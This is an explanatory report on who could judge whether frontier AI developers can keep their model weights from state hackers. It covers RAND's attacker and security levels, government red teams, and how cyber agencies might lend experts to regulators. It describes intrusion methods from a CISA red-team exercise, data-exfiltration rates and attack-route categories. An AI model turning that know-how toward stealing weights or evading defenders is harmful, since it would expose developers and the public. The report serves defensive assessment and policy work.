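# Who is competent to judge frontier AI developers' resistance to state attackers

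## What judging resistance to state attackers requires

Frontier developers are the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. They make public claims about how well they protect those models from theft, and several laws now call for public bodies to examine these claims. The hardest thing to check is whether a developer could resist a state attacker, meaning a government hacking or intelligence service, or a group working for one. Few people know from experience how the strongest of these services work, and most who do are employed by governments, security firms or the developers themselves. Who should judge a developer's resistance is an open question, and the answer depends on what judging it requires.

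### What a state would steal, and why

The main target is the file containing the model weights, the enormous set of numbers that training adjusts until an AI model performs well. Anyone who copies that file has the model. *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), a report by the American research institute RAND that supplied much of the vocabulary for this subject, compares the costs of training and running a model. Training reportedly cost $78 million for GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra, while running a finished model cost less than half a cent for about 750 words. A thief avoids the training cost and escapes the developer's monitoring and usage limits. A later RAND study, *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), adds that the thief can run and adapt the model immediately, without doing any research.

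Chen Yixin, the head of China's Ministry of State Security, named Anthropic's Claude Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber as signs of a "disruptive upgrade" in hacking capability, according to *China spy chief points at US AI models in cyber threat warning* (Martin, 2026). Chen was describing a danger to China, but an intelligence service that rates a model so highly also has a reason to want a copy.

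There is also evidence of commercial demand for what American models can do. According to a joint advisory on distillation from three US security agencies, NSA, CISA and FBI (2026), six Chinese companies have drawn billions of tokens (fragments of text) out of American models since at least late 2024, "likely with Chinese government awareness", and saved time and money by doing so. But distillation, which means training one model on another's answers, does not take the model's weights, and it is a cheaper way to get some of those capabilities than a break-in.

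Few actual thefts are publicly known. RAND counted one certain case, and arguably a second, in which one of the most capable models of its day permanently leaked. The Cipher Brief's *Helping the AI Industry Secure Unreleased Models is a National Security Priority* adds a 2023 breach of OpenAI's internal messaging system, which exposed design details, and a former Google employee whom prosecutors charged in 2024 with stealing AI trade secrets. None of these is a known case of a state taking a frontier model's weights. The lack of known cases is not very reassuring, because many of the national security experts RAND interviewed said that the great majority of the best-resourced state attacks they knew about had never become public.

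### RAND's scales of attack and defence

Anyone who calls a system secure has to specify which attackers it is secure against. RAND used interviews with 32 experts to sort attacks into five grades of operational capacity, OC1 to OC5, based on the attackers' people, time, money and existing access. The figures for each grade are rough upper limits, and each grade includes everything the lower ones can do.

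| Grade | People and time | Budget | What they start with | Typical attackers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OC1 | One person with limited expertise, several days | $1,000 | Nothing | Hobbyists; untargeted attacks |
| OC2 | One broadly capable person, several weeks | $10,000 | Their own hacking infrastructure | Professional hackers working alone |
| OC3 | Ten experienced professionals, several months | $1 million | Major attack infrastructure; or, for an insider, access to the company | Criminal syndicates, industrial spies, disgruntled employees |
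| OC4 | 100 people from several professions, a year | $10 million | Vast infrastructure, legal cover, the power to intercept communications | Leading state-sponsored groups, many intelligence agencies |
| OC5 | 1,000 people with skills years ahead of public knowledge, several years | $1 billion | State infrastructure and access built over decades | The few top-priority operations of the most capable states |

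The grades describe operations, so the same country can run operations at different grades. RAND estimates that the top cyber powers can run more than a hundred OC4 operations a year, and they reserve OC5 operations for a handful of targets. Whether a developer faces an OC5 operation depends on how badly some government wants its model.

An OC5 team has ten times the staff of an OC4 team and a hundred times the budget. For judging a defence, though, the money matters less than the team's skills, which are years ahead of public knowledge, and the access its intelligence service has accumulated over decades. The team may already have a stock of zero-days, which are software flaws unknown to the maker. RAND therefore warns against measuring security by the cost of an attack. A web browser exploit might cost $500,000 to develop, but a state that already has one can reuse it for very little.

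RAND's five security levels, SL1 to SL5, correspond to its attacker categories, OC1 to OC5, so a system at SL3 should stop OC3 attackers and one at SL4 should stop most OC4 attackers. RAND says systems at the first four levels "can likely thwart" their attackers, but describes an SL5 system only as one that "could plausibly be claimed to thwart" most OC5 operations. Experts disagree over whether anyone can build an SL5 system. RAND also lists the measures it would expect at each level. Those at SL2 include hardware keys for logging in to sensitive systems. SL3 requires two independent layers of security and a programme against disloyal insiders, while SL4 requires four layers and hardware that limits how fast data can leave. SL5 requires eight layers, and weights that are not serving customers must be kept on a network with no outside connection.

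RAND offered these lists as guidance, not as a complete standard or a compliance regime, but people still use them to grade companies. *OpenAI and Anthropic 'Highly Vulnerable' to Nation-State Hackers, Security Reviews Warn* (Faisal, 2026) relays a *Financial Times* report of 4 December in which two people familiar with the matter placed both companies at or just below SL3. *OpenAI, Anthropic Cybersecurity Gaps Raise Concerns Over China-Backed Hackers* (Mehta, 2026), working from the same report, places them below SL3. Reuters could not verify the story. If it is right, the two companies can keep out most criminals but have not reached the levels meant for defending against states.

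### Whether a control exists, and whether it would work

One of RAND's measures for SL3 is a routine sweep of the premises for unauthorised devices. An ordinary auditor can check whether this control exists by reading the schedule and the logs, talking to the guards, and perhaps watching a sweep.

No log can show whether the sweep would find a device that a top intelligence service had built to escape it. Judging that requires someone who knows what such devices look like and where services tend to put them. As an example of a tool more widely available than many security experts realise, RAND mentions a $180 USB cable, sold openly, that gives an attacker full remote control of a computer. An auditor can buy that cable and take it apart, but can't study state services' own devices this way because they aren't for sale.

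A complete list of controls can also leave model weights exposed. RAND identified 38 ways to get at the weights, in nine categories that range from stolen passwords to bribery and armed break-ins, and a strong defense against one category does not protect against the others. A developer may guard its main store very well and still lose the model through a less secure copy that somebody made for convenience.

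The usual way to go beyond a checklist is to attack the system. A penetration test is an authorised attempt to break into a stated part of a system and report the weaknesses. A red team also attacks with the owner's permission, but it imitates the aims and methods of a real adversary and often tests whether the defenders notice. The value of either test depends on who attacks. CBS News' *3 guys hacked OpenAI using a rival Anthropic model* (2026) describes how researchers from Hacktron, a small firm in India, broke into OpenAI. Their success revealed a real weakness regardless of who they were, though getting into a company is only one step towards copying its weights. If they had failed, OpenAI would have learned almost nothing about its chances against a state.

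### What a judge needs

An assessor is any person or body that examines a developer's security and gives a verdict. To judge a developer's resistance to state attackers, an assessor needs to know how those attackers operate, understand the systems that train and run AI models, have access to the developer, and be independent of it.

Judging resistance to state attackers requires knowledge of their tradecraft, meaning the methods, tools and habits by which an intelligence service breaks in, stays hidden and takes what it wants. Eight of RAND's 38 attack routes are probably beyond anyone below OC4, so a defender who has spent a career fighting criminals may never have encountered them. RAND found that even some senior security experts did not know of certain tools that states have, or assumed that the tools could not work. Its interviewees largely agreed about what attackers up to OC3 could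 do but disagreed much more about OC4 and OC5. They were especially divided over large stocks of zero-days and over side channels, which let a spy reconstruct secrets from a machine's electrical emissions or timing. RAND therefore wants the people who test defences at SL4 to have experience of dealing with intelligence agencies.

Much of this knowledge is secret. A clearance, which is a government's permission for a person to see classified information, lets an agency tell someone what it knows about a foreign intelligence service. It does not make that person an expert in counterintelligence, and many people who hold a clearance have never watched a state operation unfold.

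A veteran of state cyber operations could still misjudge security at an AI company. Model weights have to be available for researchers' experiments and customers' requests, and an assessor has to understand those uses to tell a necessary connection from a dangerous one. For example, a company can cap the rate at which data leaves its systems. Frontier models take up terabytes, and a two-terabyte file leaving at one megabyte a second would take about 23 days, long enough for someone to notice. But the cap also has to let through the model's legitimate output, and RAND's experts argued heatedly over whether that is practical. Some thought the measure extremely useful and cheap, while others thought it ineffective and ruinous to normal work. An assessor who has never seen the traffic of a large AI data centre has no basis for judging which group is right.

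How much of this knowledge an assessor can apply depends on their access to the developer's systems. For the advanced red-teaming that begins at SL3, RAND specifies an elite, well-funded external team with access to the system's design and code. No red team will have a thousand people and a billion dollars, but access can partly make up for that, because a developer can hand over in an afternoon the network plans that a foreign service might spend a year collecting. A negative verdict reached without such access is easy to dispute. Anthropic responded to the *Financial Times* report by objecting that RAND had made its assessments without access to the company's internal systems. The objection is fair up to a point, but, as Faisal notes, Anthropic's own risk report in August had put state attackers with novel chains of zero-days outside the scope of its current safeguards.

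Independence is freedom from financial, ownership or career ties that could sway the verdict. It is hard to combine with the other requirements, because the people who understand frontier training systems mostly learned about them at frontier developers. Of the 32 experts on RAND's panel, 14 were senior staff at frontier AI companies, four more had worked at such organisations, and six were government specialists in information security. Dan Lahav, who co-wrote RAND's report, is chief executive of the security firm Irregular, whose *Securing AI Model Weights* is a short summary of the work. These ties show how small the pool of experts is, but they don't show that the scales are biased. Developers are now recruiting people with intelligence backgrounds too. *AI labs hire from US intelligence to fight state espionage* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI has hired from the CIA.

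Outsiders can rarely check these qualities themselves, so they usually rely on accreditation, in which a third party formally finds that an assessor is fit to carry out a given kind of assessment. Its value depends on which kind of assessment it covers. For example, accreditation to inspect payment-card systems doesn't show that a firm understands foreign intelligence services.

### What a pass is worth

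An illustrative calculation, with invented numbers, shows how much hangs on the assessor's skill. Suppose that before any test there is a 20% chance that a developer can resist a top state service. A red team attacks. A resistant developer always passes. A weak one fails if the team finds the way in and passes if the team misses it. If *d* is the team's chance of finding the way into a weak developer, then the chance that a developer with a pass is truly resistant is

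0.2 / (0.2 + 0.8 × (1 − *d*))

In a hypothetical group of 100 such developers, 20 are resistant and 80 are weak. A team that finds a way into weak developers 60% of the time catches 48 of them and passes the other 32. It also passes the 20 resistant developers, so a developer that passes has about a 38% chance of being resistant. A team that succeeds 95% of the time passes only four weak developers, which raises that chance to about 83%. A team that never finds a way in passes all 100, so the chance stays at 20%.

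The result also depends on the starting probability that a developer can resist state attackers, and 20% looks high if the two best-known developers have not yet reached SL3. Starting from 5%, a pass from the weaker team raises the probability to about 12%, and a pass from the stronger team raises it to about 51%.

In practice, *d* depends on the adversary. The same team might find nearly every route that a criminal gang would use but miss many of those open to a state, and a clean report would read the same in either case. A team also cannot easily measure its own *d* against OC5, because it would need a set of developers known to be vulnerable to a top intelligence service. The operations that would reveal such developers seldom become known.

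### The candidates

National cyber agencies watch state operations most closely, and they could judge developers themselves or lend experts to regulators and government AI institutes. Accredited private firms could also do the work. Regulators could hire their own staff, and insurers could examine a developer before agreeing to cover it. *Governance Approaches to Securing Frontier AI* (Mitch, Malone and colleagues, 2025) compares some of these arrangements. The strictest regime it outlines relies on inspections and penetration tests by government, and is the only one it rates high for the security it would achieve. Its two opt-in schemes use third-party assessors, and a fourth option leaves developers largely to regulate themselves. A more pessimistic position is that nobody can honestly certify that a developer would withstand a top state attacker.

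## The case for national cyber agencies as judges

National cyber agencies have the best claim to knowing how state attackers work, which is the scarcest qualification for a judge. The two most important American ones are the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA). The NSA intercepts foreign communications, breaks codes and helps protect the government's most sensitive systems. CISA defends civilian federal networks and helps operators of critical infrastructure such as power grids. Both agencies and the armed services have red teams, and Mitch and colleagues at RAND argue for sending those teams into AI companies.

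### What government red teams can draw on

Some government red teams read classified reports on how Chinese and Russian services operate, then copy those methods in an exercise. The Pentagon's Cyber Assessment Program works with several intelligence agencies to do this. Such a team can try tools and software flaws that aren't publicly known, without telling the target how it learned of them. This would raise *d*, the chance in the earlier calculation of finding the way into a weak developer, for routes that only a state would use.

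Government teams also run longer campaigns than most private firms, and some have worked on isolated classified networks, which resemble what RAND recommends for protecting model weights at SL5. US military red teams need certification from the NSA and accreditation from US Cyber Command. Passing is evidence of sound training and procedures, but not of expertise in AI data centres. Pentagon teams have, however, worked with national laboratories and universities on AI assessments since at least 2022.

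Government testers also need not depend on a developer's fees, which leaves them no commercial reason to go easy on it. Government red teams already test defence contractors and critical infrastructure companies free of charge, and Mitch and colleagues propose extending the offer to American frontier developers.

Nevo, who co-wrote RAND's report on model weights, makes a more aggressive proposal in *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*. The NSA, Cyber Command and the CIA would lead "live-fire" exercises every quarter, in which teams would use zero-days, break into buildings, deceive staff and test what a rogue employee's access would allow. Nevo argues that commercial testers cannot replicate the most advanced state techniques.

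### Eight months inside a federal agency

The fullest example from Mitch and colleagues is a 2023 exercise in which CISA's red team attacked a large civilian agency of the US government. CISA published an account the next year. For five months the team imitated a state attacker without warning the agency's defenders, although a few trusted officials knew. It then spent three months working openly with the defenders.

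The team got in by two routes. The first was a known flaw in a web server, which the agency had left unpatched for three months and took more than two weeks to fix even after the team reported it to the trusted officials. The flaw gave the team access to one part of the network but not to the Windows systems. The second route was phishing emails, which deceived one employee. On a shared drive, the team then found a file of passwords that a former employee had left behind. Two powerful accounts had kept the same passwords for more than eight years. With those, the team took control of the whole Windows network, then entered the systems of a partner organisation.

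The defenders missed the campaign for all five months, though they had clues. Their security software quarantined several of the red team's tools, but staff did not always review its alerts. System administrators spent weeks investigating odd behaviour on the network without telling the security operations centre, while the red team watched them and reinstalled its tools elsewhere. A bug in one of those tools produced eight gigabytes of traffic in an afternoon without setting off an alarm. Assuming a six-hour afternoon, the same rate sustained day and night would move a two-terabyte model file in about two months.

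The exercise is good evidence for the value of long, unannounced tests, but much weaker evidence for the value of secret knowledge, because the team succeeded with publicly known techniques. A competent criminal could have used that password file just as well. A developer near SL3 ought to have fixed most of these weaknesses already, and the exercise does not indicate how CISA's team would fare against one that had.

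Mitch and colleagues say that the CISA team spent nearly 200 days testing defences, while private providers typically spend two to three months, a figure that comes from a review of vendors' websites. The 200 days presumably include part of the open phase, because the tested agency's security centre learned of the exercise after five months. Five months is still about twice as long as the typical private test. A developer could probably close that gap by paying a private firm to stay longer, but it can't buy access to classified intelligence.

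CISA also had a legal advantage, because it may hunt for weaknesses in federal systems without an agency's permission. That power does not extend to private companies, so a closer precedent for AI developers is the test described in CISA's *Enhancing Cyber Resilience*, which was done at the request of a critical infrastructure organisation.

### Starting with a purple team

Mitch and colleagues expect developers to be wary of government hackers, so they suggest beginning with a "purple team" exercise, in which attackers and defenders work together in real time. The name mixes red, for the attackers, with blue, for the defenders. The attackers try a technique, and the defenders see whether their systems detect it and adjust them if they don't. In a normal red-team exercise, the defenders don't know that a test is under way. Before a purple-team exercise, the government and the developer would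 agree on the goals, the limits and how to share the findings.

In the open phase of CISA's exercise, the team met the assessed agency's technical staff every week, and the staff became measurably faster at responding to known techniques. CISA withheld the names and locations of its own tools so that the defenders had to find them.

Announced testing is a sensible way to build trust and fix problems, but it provides little evidence of how well a developer would resist a state attacker. Defenders who know an attack is coming will watch for it, and a state attacker will not warn them. A judge would still need to run an unannounced test later.

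### What agencies had tested by late 2026

The US government was testing a lot of AI by late 2026, but the programmes it has disclosed test the models rather than their developers' security. In May, several large technology companies agreed to share models with the government for national security reviews, according to the Washington Examiner's *Big Tech companies agree to share AI models with US government*. In June, President Trump signed an executive order requiring the Treasury, the NSA and CISA to develop a classified test of models' hacking ability. Developers of models above a certain threshold can choose to give the government early access for up to 30 days, according to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026).

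The White House had completed the framework by early August, according to *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models' hacking powers* (Stanciuc, 2026). *White House Intros Classified Cybersecurity Review for Frontier AI Models* (Campus Technology, 2026) reports that officials met OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and others, but announced no agreements and kept the test standards classified.

These tests measure how well a model can break into other people's systems. A high score makes the model more attractive to thieves, but does not show whether the developer can keep them out.

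The NSA is central to this work. Defense One (2026) reported in September that the agency was helping to carry out the June order. *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* (VandeHei, 2026) describes a kind of secret regulation, in which the NSA examines unreleased models more thoroughly than the public knew and the administration has rejected or pulled back several of them. VandeHei also calls the NSA the only federal agency with the skills and staff to red-team the top models.

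The NSA denied that it was slowing technology down. In a statement quoted in *NSA says it's collaborating with AI labs against foreign threats* (Lotz, 2026), it said that foreign services "are actively targeting" AI labs' "models, research, and people" and that it was working with the labs to counter them. The agency did not mention testing the labs' defences. Such tests could be happening in secret, since neither side has much reason to publicise them.

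The federal "Super Intelligence Force", which Trump announced on 4 October, has no publicly known role in testing developers' security. Its leader, Jay Clayton, is the director of national intelligence and oversees the NSA. Its members include the vice president and the treasury secretary (Carter, 2026, *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton*). *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton to lead new 'Super Intelligence Force'* (Fortune, 2026) describes its work as outreach to AI companies, infrastructure providers, religious organisations and others. Clayton could presumably use the force to arrange security tests, but that would be a new task.

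The best-known British testing also concerns models. The government's AI Security Institute examines what models can do and whether their safeguards hold, sometimes jointly with its American counterpart. The National Cyber Security Centre publishes guidance on protecting AI systems, which is very different from testing a particular developer's defences by attacking them and reporting the result.

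### Whether there are enough people

Government red teams were overstretched before anyone asked them to test AI companies. Mitch and colleagues list staffing, retention and heavy demand from the military as chronic problems, and cuts followed in early 2025. Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump Administration Shakes Up CISA with Staff and Funding Cuts* quotes Christopher Chenoweth, a penetration tester on a CISA contract, who wrote that Elon Musk's Department of Government Efficiency had cut "our entire red team and all support roles", more than 100 people, and then a second team about a week later. CISA replied that it had ended contracts but laid off none of its own red team, and that the team's work had continued without interruption. Both accounts can be true, because an agency that relies on contractors can lose a lot of testing capacity without dismissing an employee.

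CISA as a whole lost nearly 1,000 people, almost a third of its workforce (Greig, 2026, *Lawmakers call for investigation into impact of CISA staffing cuts*). It has been trying to rebuild. In September 2026 about 250 prospective hires were waiting for clearance (DiMolfetta, 2026, *CISA has roughly 250 prospective hires awaiting clearance, agency chief says*), and an October strategy set a yearlong schedule for reviewing the agency's capabilities (DiMolfetta, 2026, *CISA plans service review, sharper focus on critical infrastructure threats*). But the red team is still working, and new advice in August drew on its assessments of two critical infrastructure organisations (Bennet, 2026, *CISA Rolls Out Red Team Advisory to Sharpen Cyber Defense Practices*).

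The strongest reason to think the shortage is manageable is that there are few frontier developers. Suppose there are five and each test takes a team eight months. Testing each developer once a year would keep three or four teams busy full time, which a determined government could manage. Nevo's quarterly schedule would need more than 13 teams if each test took that long, so those exercises would have to be much shorter or far better funded. The main difficulty would be finding people with state-level skills, especially on government pay.

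### Showing weaknesses to a government that can punish

A developer that lets in a government red team may be giving evidence to its regulator. In the strictest regime that Mitch and colleagues outline, government teams would test the developers of the largest models and report the results to a new regulator. Fines for unfixed critical violations could start at $10 million and grow by, for instance, $5 million a day. The regulator could also suspend training and name the company publicly. A security chief facing those penalties would have good reason to steer the testers towards the best-defended systems.

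Mitch and colleagues soften this in two ways. The regulator would normally start with a repair plan, allowing 30 days to fix a critical failure. It would fine the developer only for not carrying out the plan. In their voluntary alternative, the red team would mainly advise the developer, and other companies would receive anonymised lessons if the developer consented. The voluntary version makes it much safer for a developer to be candid, but gives the public no verdict on any particular company. A middle course would be to tell the regulator only whether the developer had fixed the serious problems by a deadline.

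### Attack and defence in the same agency

The NSA protects American systems and breaks into foreign ones, and the two jobs can conflict. Suppose its red team finds a zero-day in software that both a frontier developer and a foreign ministry use. If the NSA tells the developer, the software's maker will probably fix the flaw, and the agency will lose a way into the ministry. If the NSA keeps quiet, the developer remains exposed and may receive a better verdict than it deserves.

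The US government uses the Vulnerabilities Equities Process to decide whether to disclose a security flaw or keep it secret. Under a charter that the White House published in 2017, a board from several departments weighs the two options, and the NSA provides its secretariat. The process is a check on the NSA, but outsiders cannot see most of the board's decisions. A red team could sometimes avoid this choice by recommending a general defence, such as isolating the vulnerable machine, without revealing the flaw.

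The conflict is sharper under Nevo's plan, because the developer's staff might discover any zero-day used in an exercise. Agencies would be tempted to save their best tools for real operations. A developer could then pass an NSA test without facing the agency's full abilities, but a foreign service of similar skill would use all of its own.

Developers also have things the NSA wants for itself. Its deputy director has said that the agency wants access to "all" AI models (DiMolfetta 2026, *NSA wants access to 'all' AI models, top official says*). VandeHei reports that Anthropic, OpenAI and, to a lesser extent, Google told the agency about unexpectedly fast progress on mathematics that could help break encryption. The administration asked them to pause that work, and intelligence officials feared, among other things, that China might steal it. A code-breaking agency has an obvious use for such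 research, and its testers would learn where the companies keep it. The government could forbid testers to share what they see with the agency's other branches, but a developer would have no good way to check that they obeyed.

Britain has a similar problem, since the National Cyber Security Centre is part of GCHQ, the signals intelligence agency. CISA is a better choice in this respect because it has no spying mission, but it relies on spy agencies for much of what makes a government judge attractive.

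### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

The government is also a customer of the companies it would judge, and is opposing one of them in court. Anthropic asked for assurances that the government would not use its model Claude for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans. The government refused any restrictions, and the Pentagon designated the company a supply-chain risk.

Courts have disagreed about the designations that followed. In August 2026 a federal court in California found that a parallel designation, under a different law, was unconstitutional retaliation for Anthropic's speech. On 25 September a federal appeals court upheld the Pentagon's designation by two votes to one. The majority accepted the argument that Anthropic's ability to influence its own models was a security risk. In October Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, according to The Next Web's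 *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case* (2026). The ruling still stood in mid-November, according to the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026).

The appeals court considered the risk that Anthropic itself might interfere with a product the military relied on, which is a separate matter from whether Anthropic could keep out Chinese or Russian spies. Still, the NSA is part of the Defense Department, so an NSA red team at Anthropic would come from the department the company is fighting. After the California ruling, Anthropic could plausibly call an unfavorable verdict another act of retaliation, and outsiders without access to the evidence would struggle to tell whether the company was right.

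The government would find it difficult to invent a failure, because a red team that had really reached the weights could show the developer its route. The government could more easily be unfair by testing one company harder than its rivals, or by leaking one company's results. It might also pass a developer too easily. The NSA says its collaboration allows companies to develop their technology "at full speed with confidence", and an agency with that goal may be reluctant to report that a favoured developer should stop and rebuild its defences.

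Anthropic and the government have still kept working together. VandeHei reports that the private talks about encryption had been going on since the summer. In early December, the White House promoted a joint statement by Anthropic and OpenAI on their findings. Technical staff can evidently cooperate while their employers are in court. But a public verdict would need firmer protection than goodwill, such as a law that gives every developer the same tests and keeps the results from officials who buy AI or litigate against its makers. CISA, part of the Department of Homeland Security, would be further from this dispute, but it answers to the same president.

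### What other regulators would receive

A classified assessment is of limited use to a regulator in California or Brussels whose staff lack US clearances. The staff might learn that a developer had passed but not how hard the red team had tried, so they could not tell how much confidence the pass justified.

The June order has already raised this problem for model tests. Breaking Defense (2026) reports that the agencies may not even tell a developer how its model scored, and quotes Christopher Koopman of the Abundance Institute complaining that the NSA decides through a test "you can't see or contest". The *CAISI Letter* (2026) from Senator Budd's office cites reports that the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the federal body that evaluates AI models, has been told to stop publishing its findings.

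Agencies can share some results without exposing their sources. In 2023 the NSA and CISA published a list of common weaknesses drawn from many red-team assessments, without tying them to particular organisations. Such advice helps defenders, but a regulator deciding whether one developer has told the truth needs findings about that developer. A European regulator could ask a European agency to do the testing. An American developer would have to let a foreign government's hackers study the systems that hold its weights, and the US government might well object.

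## The case for lending agency experts to regulators and AI institutes

A regulator whose staff lack clearances could borrow cleared experts from a cyber agency. The regulator would keep the legal power to question and penalise a developer, and the agency would supply knowledge of state attackers. An NSA specialist might spend a year at a civilian AI institute, working beside engineers who have trained large models. Together they would understand both the attackers and the systems under attack, which few individuals do. The NSA itself would not give the verdict, which would matter to a developer that distrusts a spy agency or is fighting the Pentagon in court.

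### Lending staff

In a secondment, an organisation lends an employee to another for a fixed time. The lender usually keeps paying the salary, sometimes reimbursed by the borrower, and the borrower directs the daily work. The employee remains bound by secrecy rules, so an NSA officer on loan could tell uncleared colleagues to inspect a certain part of a network, but not which intercepted message had raised the suspicion.

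A loan of an employee from one US federal agency to another is called a detail, and the borrowing agency normally reimburses the salary. The Intergovernmental Personnel Act of 1970 covers loans between federal agencies and state governments, universities and certain non-profit organisations. It would let CISA lend an expert to California, for instance, or let the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) borrow one from RAND. The two sides negotiate how to split the cost. A loan can last up to two years and be extended for up to two more, and a federal employee who takes one must agree to stay in the civil service afterwards for as long as the loan lasted. For-profit companies cannot take part, which rules out most security firms and the frontier developers.

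The Institute for Law & AI's *Building AI surge capacity* (2025) names the Act as one of three promising ways to bring AI specialists into government, but concludes that existing hiring and clearance procedures are too slow for a national security crisis. A loan from the NSA avoids much of that delay because the officer already has a clearance.

The European Commission borrows "seconded national experts" from EU governments. The home employer keeps paying the salary, the Commission adds an allowance, and the expert must take instructions only from the Commission. A national cyber agency could lend someone to the Commission's AI Office in this way, though the agency would still decide which of its secrets the expert could share.

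### Testing side by side

CAISI, part of the federal standards agency NIST, already tests models jointly with other agencies. In May 2026 it announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. According to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*, CAISI had by then completed more than 40 evaluations, often on versions with reduced safeguards, and staff from across government could take part.

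The other agencies contribute through the TRAINS Taskforce, which CAISI chairs. NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Establishes New U.S. Government Taskforce* records that the NSA and CISA were founding members in November 2024 and that participants came from more than ten agencies by May 2026. Each member contributes its own experts and equipment, so they share the cost. In a March presentation, NIST (2026) explained that CAISI shares results confidentially with its partners to help them improve their safeguards, and that the taskforce passes findings to national security agencies. The agreements don't entitle the public to see anything.

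The government could use the same structure to test developers' defences, with NSA testers working under CAISI's lead. But it would need new agreements. The current ones waive a developer's terms of service so that testers can "jailbreak" a model (trick it past its safeguards). They don't permit testers to break into the company's network or deceive its staff.

### Writing down what an agency knows

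An agency can also write a threat briefing that leaves out its secret sources. It might warn that foreign services target the small chips that let engineers restart a server remotely, without revealing which operation uncovered this. The agency pays for the briefing and controls its text, and the regulator can show it to anyone the agency allows. The Bank of England's CBEST scheme for testing banks also relies on written intelligence about likely attackers.

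Briefings would help because an assessor has to decide which attacks to look for. Devin Lynch, a former White House cyber official, told Cybersecurity Dive that "capability assessments are only as good as the threat models behind them". He was talking about tests of AI models, but the point applies at least as strongly to tests of a developer's defences.

The United States is working on a more ambitious version. The Trump administration's AI Action Plan calls for the Pentagon, the intelligence agencies and NIST to lead the development of technical standards for high-security AI data centres. As of March, NIST planned to look for gaps in existing standards, then draft a baseline and stricter add-ons. An assessor without a clearance could use such standards to check a data centre against requirements that intelligence agencies had helped to write. But the assessor could not ask the agencies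 whether one developer's unusual design defeats the purpose of a requirement. Someone who knows the relevant secrets has to examine the design to answer that.

### Britain's institute

Britain comes closest to this model, although its institute has no regulatory power. The AI Security Institute is part of the government's science and technology department and has £66 million a year and more than 100 technical staff, some of them from leading AI companies. Its interim director, Adam Beaumont, was chief AI officer at GCHQ, and some of its policy and operations staff came from the national security community. When the government renamed the institute in February 2025, it said the institute would build on the National Cyber Security Centre's expertise, according to ADS's *UK AI Security Institute established*.

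Much of this is recruitment and partnership, not lending. The institute's description of its workforce gives no number for staff on loan from GCHQ or the National Cyber Security Centre. Transformer's *UK AISI hires ex-GCHQ AI chief as interim director* predicts that Beaumont's appointment will strengthen ties with the intelligence agencies. That is plausible, but one well-connected director cannot supply the current knowledge of a working counterintelligence team. The institute is also a partner of GCHQ and the National Cyber Security Centre in the Laboratory for AI Security Research, which began with £8.22 million of government money, as Sims reported in the magazine *Security Matters*.

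The institute also helps intelligence agencies. The NSA's British counterparts have said they got access to Anthropic's Mythos through it, according to Axios' *NSA using Anthropic's Mythos despite blacklist* (2026). An intelligence agency has more reason to lend people to a body that can offer it something in return.

The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) reports that the institute recently tested models from Anthropic and OpenAI and found they could complete a 32-step attack on a corporate network much faster than a skilled human, who would need about 20 hours. If the institute instead examined a developer's defences and found them weak, it could advise the developer and warn ministers, but it could not order repairs.

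### CAISI and the NSA

Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* puts CAISI's funding at about $15 million this year, roughly a sixth of its British counterpart's, and says the British institute has more than three times as many staff. It also describes CAISI's technical staff as among the strongest in Washington, but no developer or federal agency is legally required to listen to them.

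Horizon, an organisation that places technical specialists in government, reports in *Who's doing what on AI security in the US government?* that the NSA's AI Security Center works with CAISI on evaluations. Supporters of lending experts want this kind of arrangement. The White House's June executive order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, reversed the relationship for the new classified tests of hacking ability. The NSA's director decides which models cross the threshold, and NIST only advises on the design of the tests and the voluntary framework around them. In May, Nextgov/FCW's *Anticipated executive order could give NSA a role* (2026) cited a *Washington Post* report that spy agencies and the Commerce Department, which contains NIST, disagreed over who should evaluate models. Horizon adds that OpenAI and others argued for a civilian agency.

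CAISI's leadership has been unstable too. In April the White House removed its new head, Collin Burns, after four days, partly because of its hostility to Burns's former employer, Anthropic, according to Transformer. The next director, Chris Fall, resigned in July after three months, and NIST's director took over temporarily (Bennet, 2026, *Chris Fall Steps Down as CAISI Director*). The national cyber director, Sean Cairncross, was among the officials behind the order to stop publishing, according to a *Wall Street Journal* account cited in Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*. In 2026, CAISI could not give borrowed experts much of the distance from national security politics that a civilian institute is supposed to provide.

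The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) is the US document that bears most directly on developers' own defences, and it does not involve CAISI. In it, President Trump gave the Pentagon, the Energy Department, the director of national intelligence and the NSA 120 days to form partnerships with "willing" companies to help secure the most advanced American AI. The help may include threat intelligence, joint red-team exercises, staff vetting and better protection for data centres. The agencies would therefore lend their expertise directly to the developers. This could improve security considerably, but the memorandum doesn't provide for a regulator to receive the findings or for anyone to issue a verdict on the developers' security.

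### Europe and California

ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, supports the Commission department that contains the AI Office, including a unit there that works on cybersecurity. Pisonero Hernández reports this in *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office*, citing a parliamentary answer by the commissioner Henna Virkkunen, and adds that Anthropic had offered ENISA access to Mythos. In July 2026 the Commission also assigned ENISA to help write a blueprint for access to advanced models and build a secure platform for testing AI for cybersecurity, according to ICTbusiness' *EC Presents EU Action Plan on Cybersecurity and AI*. The Commission also plans a separate evaluation capacity to support the AI Office from 2027.

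ENISA can lend general security expertise, but it does not conduct espionage, and EU treaties leave national security to the member states. National agencies hold the first-hand knowledge of Chinese or Russian tradecraft, so the Commission would have to borrow experts from them. That would again put a foreign government's staff inside an American developer.

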